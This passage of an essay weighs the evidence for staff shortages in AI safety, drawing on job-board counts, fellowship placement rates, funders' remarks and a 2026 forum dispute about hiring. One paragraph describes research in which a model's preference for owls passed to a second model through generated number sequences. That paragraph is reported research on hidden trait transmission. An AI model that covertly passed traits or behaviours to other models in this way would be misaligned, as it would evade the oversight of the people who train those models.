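Alexander also named five established organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply fund them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund moved millions after a month or two of investigation by temporary staff. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations wanted to diversify their funders, some could make use of more money but not well enough to meet the funding bar, and others were waiting for his staff to review them. Most of the new staff time would go into the slower work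 of deciding what the field lacks and recruiting founders to provide it.

An earlier remark by Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, helps explain that choice. He agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical funding, but when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. More grantmakers would not fix this unless they could also find founders. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving gave another reason in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*. When his team neglects an area, it often lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. Hiring more beginners would mainly help with time.

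The funders reporting this shortage are also advertising for applicants, although an extended deadline is better evidence of a shortage than a survey answer. 80,000 Hours added that several funders had told it they were worried about finding enough staff. It disclosed that Coefficient Giving was its main funder and the writer's former employer.

### What the published evidence rests on

The April review covered sources from roughly the previous three years. It reached a different degree of confidence for each kind of job.

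| Kind of job | The reviewer's verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Plenty of juniors, too few senior researchers and research managers; possibly too few security specialists | MATS and BlueDot interviews, the 2023 expert survey, job postings |
| Policy and governance | Probably short of political operators and of people who know both technology and policy | Interviews from 2023, unpublished data |
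| Operations and fieldbuilding | Among the hardest posts to fill, especially senior ones | Five unpublished interviews, employers' accounts |
| Grantmaking | Too few people for the money available | Posts by current and former grantmakers |
| Leadership | Probably short | Anecdotes, the 2024 forum survey |
| Founding organisations | No solid evidence either way | Anecdotes |

The reviewer warned that the evidence came from very few people. Most of the material on grantmaking came from Coefficient Giving staff, and Kidd and MATS supplied much of the rest. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), 80,000 Hours told newsletter readers that the field lacked research managers, executives, founders and mid-career professionals, based on a conversation with Kidd. It said that other leaders were telling it similar things, but named none. Much of the agreement among the MATS report,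 the newsletter and the review therefore traces back to MATS.

The reviewer had been involved in AI safety for only four months and asked more experienced people to check the draft, including Kidd, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, and both interviewers from the generalist study. Their comments probably corrected mistakes, but they aren't independent evidence because these people were checking a summary of their own claims.

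### Employers that nobody has properly surveyed

Some of the gaps in the evidence are surprising given how confidently people speak about shortages. 80,000 Hours told readers that the field lacked founders, but the reviewer knew of no incubator that had said publicly whether it struggled to find good ones. Funders other than Coefficient Giving had said little about their hiring needs. The latest good estimate of the field's size the reviewer could find was from 2023, so nobody could say what share of posts was vacant. There was also no forecast of how AI's growing ability to find software flaws would change demand for security experts.

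The largest gap was in governance, where the reviewer found almost no current public information on what employers need. Respondents to the 2025 survey thought one to three years of policy experience, which could include legal work or contributing to public consultations, was plenty to start making a difference. MATS's interviewees that autumn wanted direct experience of government, and BlueDot's hiring managers wanted policy leads with strong networks there. The survey respondents may have been describing junior posts and the other two groups senior ones, but none of the three inquiries published separate findings for think tanks, lobbying groups, government departments and company policy teams.

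Before a summit in February 2026, CEA asked the leaders attending which areas most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular answers. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14. One critic estimated that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk, so the ranking may not hold more widely. Anyone who followed it would be moving money towards the employers whose hiring needs are least documented.

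## 2026: checking stated needs against job postings, applicants and careers

Leaders' survey answers about what the field lacks can be checked against the jobs their organisations advertise, how many applicants they reject for each hire, how long their searches take, what they pay, and where graduates of training programmes end up. By 2026 several people had collected such data for AI safety, though all of these measures can be misleading.

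Job advertisements miss posts that employers fill through promotion, personal connections or recruiters. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the 80,000 Hours headhunting service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. The service draws on a database of more than 16,000 people, but about half of the people employers eventually hired for these jobs had never been in it.

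Counts of applicants don't show how many are worth interviewing. *Thank You For Your Time*, a study of people seeking jobs in effective altruism, cites an estimate of 47 to 124 rejections for every open post. Employers' answers are more informative. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 describes a survey of 91 organisations that use its job board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of top candidates, and the number of weaker candidates from it had grown since 2024.

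Recruiters in the wider job market also had many applicants but struggled to find qualified people. *Job-Seekers Find the Market ‘Challenging to Break Through’* (Shibu, 2026) reports on a global LinkedIn survey whose respondents included 6,500 human resources professionals. Applications per post had doubled since spring 2022, yet most recruiters found it harder to find qualified people. *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (Munis, 2026) puts the share at two-thirds. *Tech jobs market in 2026, part 3* (Orosz, 2026), which drew on more than 50 hiring managers and job seekers in technology, found that some recruiters had given up on unsolicited applications because AI tools had written so many of them. Reporting a shortage despite hundreds of applicants is therefore no sign that AI safety employers are unusually fussy.

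Pay would be good evidence of shortages if somebody tracked it over time, but one advertisement shows it only at a single point. In summer 2026, 80,000 Hours offered £112,000 to £130,000 in London for someone to run its candidate database, and £84,000 to £109,000 for a headhunter, who did not need recruiting experience. The database role could pay more because candidates are scarcer or because it carries more responsibility.

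### Counting the vacancies

Most counts of AI safety vacancies rely on the 80,000 Hours job board. Its staff choose which posts to list, aiming to include only jobs that could help someone build a career reducing the largest risks from AI. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports an average of 63 AI-related posts a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, then a record month in January 2025. Part of the growth may come from the staff getting better at finding posts. Demand for policy skills also rose on the board after mid-2023, about when 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings, so the board partly reflects what its staff were looking for.

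The largest analysis is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which covers the AI safety and security posts that 80,000 Hours listed between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Conor Barnes, who manages its job board, supplied the data. 80,000 Hours had already tagged each post with one or more important skills, and the analyst counted the tags. Research appeared on 43% of posts, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, operations on about 19% and information security on 19%. The operations figure is too high because the same tag also covered strategy until mid-2024.

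The analyst then sorted some of the 540 employers by type, mostly using simple rules, after finding that an AI model had misclassified many private companies as nonprofits. The four groups in the table account for 1,700 posts, fewer than half of the total, and leave out most of the small companies.

| Employers | Posts | Most common skills, as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Six large AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
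| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, accounted for 215 of the 386 public posts. Only 20 of the other 171 called for software engineering, so an engineer reading the table might greatly overestimate the number of government openings.

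If the two counts cover the same kinds of post, about 1,870 of the 3,654 posts date from 2023 and 2024, based on the monthly averages for those years. That leaves about 1,790 for the 14 months from January 2025, or roughly 125 a month. On this estimate, vacancies were still growing, but more slowly than between 2023 and 2024, when they rose 67%.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours told newsletter readers that its job board had more than 300 open AI safety posts. If employers added 125 a month and the total was steady, the average post stayed on the board for at least 300/125 = 2.4 months. This is the nearest thing to a published figure for how long the field's vacancies last, but it is a poor measure. It understates hiring time for an employer that takes applications for six weeks and then spends five months on interviews, and it overstates the difficulty of hiring for a company that leaves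 one advertisement up all year to hire ten engineers.

### What happens to the fellows

The supply of new researchers is easier to see. Kairos and Constellation forecast 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026. The April 2026 review of published evidence reports, from its writer's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If all of them accepted 3%, those places would attract about 67,000 to 83,000 applications, though from far fewer people, since many apply to several programmes.

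MATS told prospective applicants for autumn 2026 that applying would take one or two hours, which may be true of the initial form. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, two on a programming test and three on a work test. yeedrag had heard that the cohort accepted 8% of applicants, so MATS may be less selective than some less famous programmes.

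The reviewer also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers evidently either think most applicants aren't good enough or can't tell which ones are. People assessing thousands of applications have little time for each, and the reviewer noted that even the best assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance.

The job board lists about 1,500 posts a year, 43% of them tagged for research, which would make around 650 research posts for more than 2,000 fellows. This comparison exaggerates the surplus of fellows, because some employers hire fellows without advertising and some fellows go on to doctorates. But 80,000 Hours also lists some fellowships and vacancies that no beginner could fill, which makes the surplus look smaller.

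Programmes answer such doubts with placement rates. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows over four years, that about 80% of alumni work directly on AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. That would be about 45 founders but fewer organisations, because founders often work in pairs or threes.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI. He found that about 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

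Clay asked readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. He had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract data and his own judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who worked in AI safety. He could count only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left the field might have less reason to mention it. If the profiles covered half of all alumni and 50% of the rest remained in the field, the true rate would be 65%.

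His sample also included people still taking part in a fellowship. Of the 647 people, 72 had gone on to another fellowship after the one he was studying. He thought this was inefficient, though one commenter replied that some people need six months of support rather than three. Moving between fellowships keeps people in the field but does not fill vacancies. One in five alumni did this after ERA, a fellowship he concluded might be an earlier step than its reputation suggests.

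In MATS's own data, too, "working" on AI safety does not always mean working for an employer. MATS followed up the fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But a third of the fellows were doing independent research and 22% were studying for doctorates, while only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found a job by December 2024. MATS can reasonably count an independent researcher on a grant as a success, but that researcher does not add to the staff of any employer in its surveys.

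A later MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the answers, the survey was voluntary and engaged, successful alumni were much more likely to reply. Not everyone who enters the industry works on safety. A forum commenter citing MATS's data said that 10% of alumni were working to make AI more capable, and Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 people worked outside the safety teams at the largest AI companies.

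None of these numbers measures how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Clay called that question the "golden egg" and asked for help with it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that nobody seems to have taken it up, and that a programme's placement rate can differ between its blog and its recruitment page. The author, who had worked at a large organisation, put the difference down to figures being updated at different times. MATS has at least surveyed its alumni about its impact, and 10% said it had brought forward a publication by more than six months, while another 14% said by one to six months. This suggests a modest effect on most people's output, if alumni can judge that.

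### Information security

Security experts came first when CEA polled AI safety experts in 2023, and the job board seems to confirm the result. Of the 645 posts at six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek), 314 (49%) called for information security. Anthropic had the most posts, 253, but 45.5% of them called for information security, close to the overall share, so it didn't distort the total. Among all other employers, only 369 of 3,009 posts (12%) called for security skills.

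However, the 49% is a share of the posts that 80,000 Hours chose to list, which are a small part of what the companies advertise. During an earlier dispute over whether the board should carry OpenAI's jobs, Barnes explained that it now listed only OpenAI's security posts and direct safety work. If a company had 200 vacancies, including 15 in security and 15 in safety research, a board that listed only those 30 would show that half needed security skills, although security made up 7.5% of the company's hiring. The figure therefore does not show what AI companies mostly need.

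The raw number is more useful, because 314 security posts in three years is real demand from employers with money to pay for it. Both the survey and the postings indicate that AI companies want these people, but the postings can't show that the companies struggle to find them. That would require data on how long the posts stayed empty or how many acceptable people applied. Of the 314 posts, 129 also asked for software engineering and only 52 for research skills, so many candidates could come from the ordinary software industry, which trains security engineers in large numbers. The April review found very few programmes that prepare people for AI security, but this gap might matter little if companies can recruit from banks and cloud providers.

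The same person wrote the job-board analysis and the April review, so the review's statement that security skills are in demand is not independent evidence.

### Iterators

MATS's interviewees asked for Iterators in both 2024 and 2025. The job board has no such tag, and its "research" tag covers both inventing an agenda and running its experiments. The closest match is the combination of research and software engineering, which appeared on 362 posts across the field, or about 120 a year. Of the 362, 111 were at AI companies and 45 at the UK AI Security Institute.

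Some companies do more than advertise for Iterators. Anthropic runs a fellows programme whose projects closely match an Iterator's work. In one, fellows had a model that "loves owls" generate sequences of numbers, trained a second model on those sequences, and found that the second model also came to prefer owls. The effect persisted after rigorous filtering but occurred only when both models shared the same base model. Anthropic probably expects to want such people, since it devotes researchers' time and computing budget to training them, although it may also want the research.

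Postings and surveys therefore match on the type of researcher wanted, but they seem to differ on experience. MATS's later interviewees wanted people who needed little supervision, while 80,000 Hours found in March 2025 that most AI posts were for people with one to four or five to nine years' experience, and that few were for senior people. 80,000 Hours thought its numbers understated demand for senior people, since employers often told it that they would love to hire people with decades of experience but might not advertise such jobs. Employers may also advertise for someone with two years' experience and then choose an applicant with seven.

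Both kinds of evidence suggest that beginners will face strong competition for Iterator jobs, despite the reported shortage. Few posts were at entry level, and the fellowships produce many times more people each year than there are posts combining research with engineering (about 120).

### Senior generalists

Employers and programme leaders said in 2026 that experienced managers and operators were the hardest people to find. The job-board analysis identified 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations over three years by searching for titles such as "Chief", "Director", "Head" and "Founder". These were one in ten of the posts analysed, or about two and a half per organisation. Management was among the main skills for 52% of the leadership posts, operations for 36%, policy for 34% and research for 9%.

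The analyst concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong approach, but the data support this only weakly, as the analyst's own caution about technical skills implies. 80,000 Hours tags only the most important skills for each post, so a research institute looking for a director may tag the job "management" while expecting every serious candidate to have done research. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to seniority. A "Head of Operations" at a group of six people may be a first manager's job, while a senior programme manager with 20 years' experience is not counted in the 349. The analyst also expected the board to heavily under-represent senior posts.

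80,000 Hours has had mixed results in its own hiring. At the end of 2025 it had 50 staff, 15 of them in operations, its largest team. One large hiring round that year brought in three recruits for operations and four for other teams. Three multi-day assessments for career advisers had led to only one signed recruit by the time of the report. That operations hiring went better than the search for advisers suggests that generalists aren't scarce everywhere, but 80,000 Hours is unusually well placed to find people because it runs the job board and a headhunting service.

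The job postings show that organisations want leaders with management experience, but they can't show a shortage of them. Employers' accounts of individual hiring rounds are still better evidence of that. Nobody has tracked experienced professionals trying to enter the field as Clay tracked fellows, so there is no record of how many got in and how many gave up.

### The dispute of February 2026

On 13 February 2026, Nick asked in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* why strong candidates still struggled to find work. He wrote that every new post on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. If the problems were urgent, the organisations had money and capable people were applying, he couldn't see why employers didn't create more jobs. It looked to him as though they already had enough staff.

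Barnes replied within two hours that applicants often had great credentials but still weren't a fit, because the jobs required both a particular skill and deep knowledge of effective altruism or AI safety. He also wrote that a field can need more people than its organisations have the capacity to manage, and he thought Nick underrated how hard it is to coordinate a growing team. He agreed that jobs at effective altruist organisations were very competitive, but added that there were many valuable jobs elsewhere.

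Nick replied that the first point described any employer with many good applicants. An employer with 300 of them picks the one who will be useful soonest and has no reason to train anybody. By contrast, he said, technology companies that were truly short of staff in the pandemic hired quickly and accepted imperfect candidates. On the second point, he asked why more money wasn't going into middle management, onboarding and training if managers were the limit.

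Suppose an organisation advertises one post and receives 300 applications, three of them from people good enough to hire. The applicants see 299 rejections and conclude that the field has more people than it can use. Two of those rejected were good enough to hire, and the employer may tell them so. The director, however, has only three possible recruits. If each has an even chance of dropping out, perhaps to take another offer, there is a one in eight chance that the search finds nobody.

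Suppose ten organisations each advertise a similar post and the same 300 people apply to all of them, making 3,000 applications. If three posts are filled and seven stay empty, 297 people have ten rejections each. The directors of the seven organisations could tell a surveyor that they are short of talent, and the 297 applicants could write that they applied everywhere and were rejected. Both reports would be true, though neither group can see the other's evidence.

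The example supports Barnes only if the hiring bar is set at the right level. If 30 of the rejected applicants could do the job after three months' training, part of the shortage is of trainers, and Nick's question about funding them still applies. Barnes had already conceded that capacity was limited, and programmes such as Generator, announced two months later, partly address this. The comparison with technology companies is weaker, because a company with thousands of staff can spread its new recruits among hundreds of managers, while a nonprofit of 15 people that doubles in size may have only two managers.

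Other commenters cared more about the advertising than the hiring. One compared the movement to a restaurant that promotes its tacos across the city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are delicious, people who drove across town will think the restaurant is badly run and may not return. He thought the restaurant could keep advertising as long as it said how many tacos it had.

Another commenter argued that employers gained little from having so many applicants, and that the best would not be noticeably worse if only a tenth as many applied. Whether this is true depends on how well employers can judge applicants. Suppose that the amount of work applicants would produce in a year follows a bell curve, with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. An employer with perfect tests would then hire someone producing about 158 units from a group of 300, which is 12% more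 than the 141 units expected from a group of 30. If test scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with actual performance, the figures fall to about 129 and 120, a difference of 7%.

That gain requires 1,080 hours from the other 270 people, at four hours each. The extra eight or nine units a year are worth about 150 hours of an average applicant's work, so the recruit would need to stay for around seven years to make up the time. This calculation assumes that everyone's hours are equally valuable and that the smaller group is a random sample of the larger. If the strongest people are most likely to be put off, a cap on applications would lose more than eight or nine units a year. One commenter proposed closing a post after about 70 applications, but a charity worker in the same thread doubted that employers could discourage weak applicants without also losing the few people they need.

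A commenter who was trying to change careers, with small children and a demanding job, replied to the restaurant comparison. The commenter had not gone to a top college, had little time for applications, and saw no point in applying if employers could fill their posts with committed graduates of elite universities. "But then, I'd like to know that", the commenter wrote. An employer could answer by stating in its next advertisement how many people applied last time and how many of them it would have been willing to hire.
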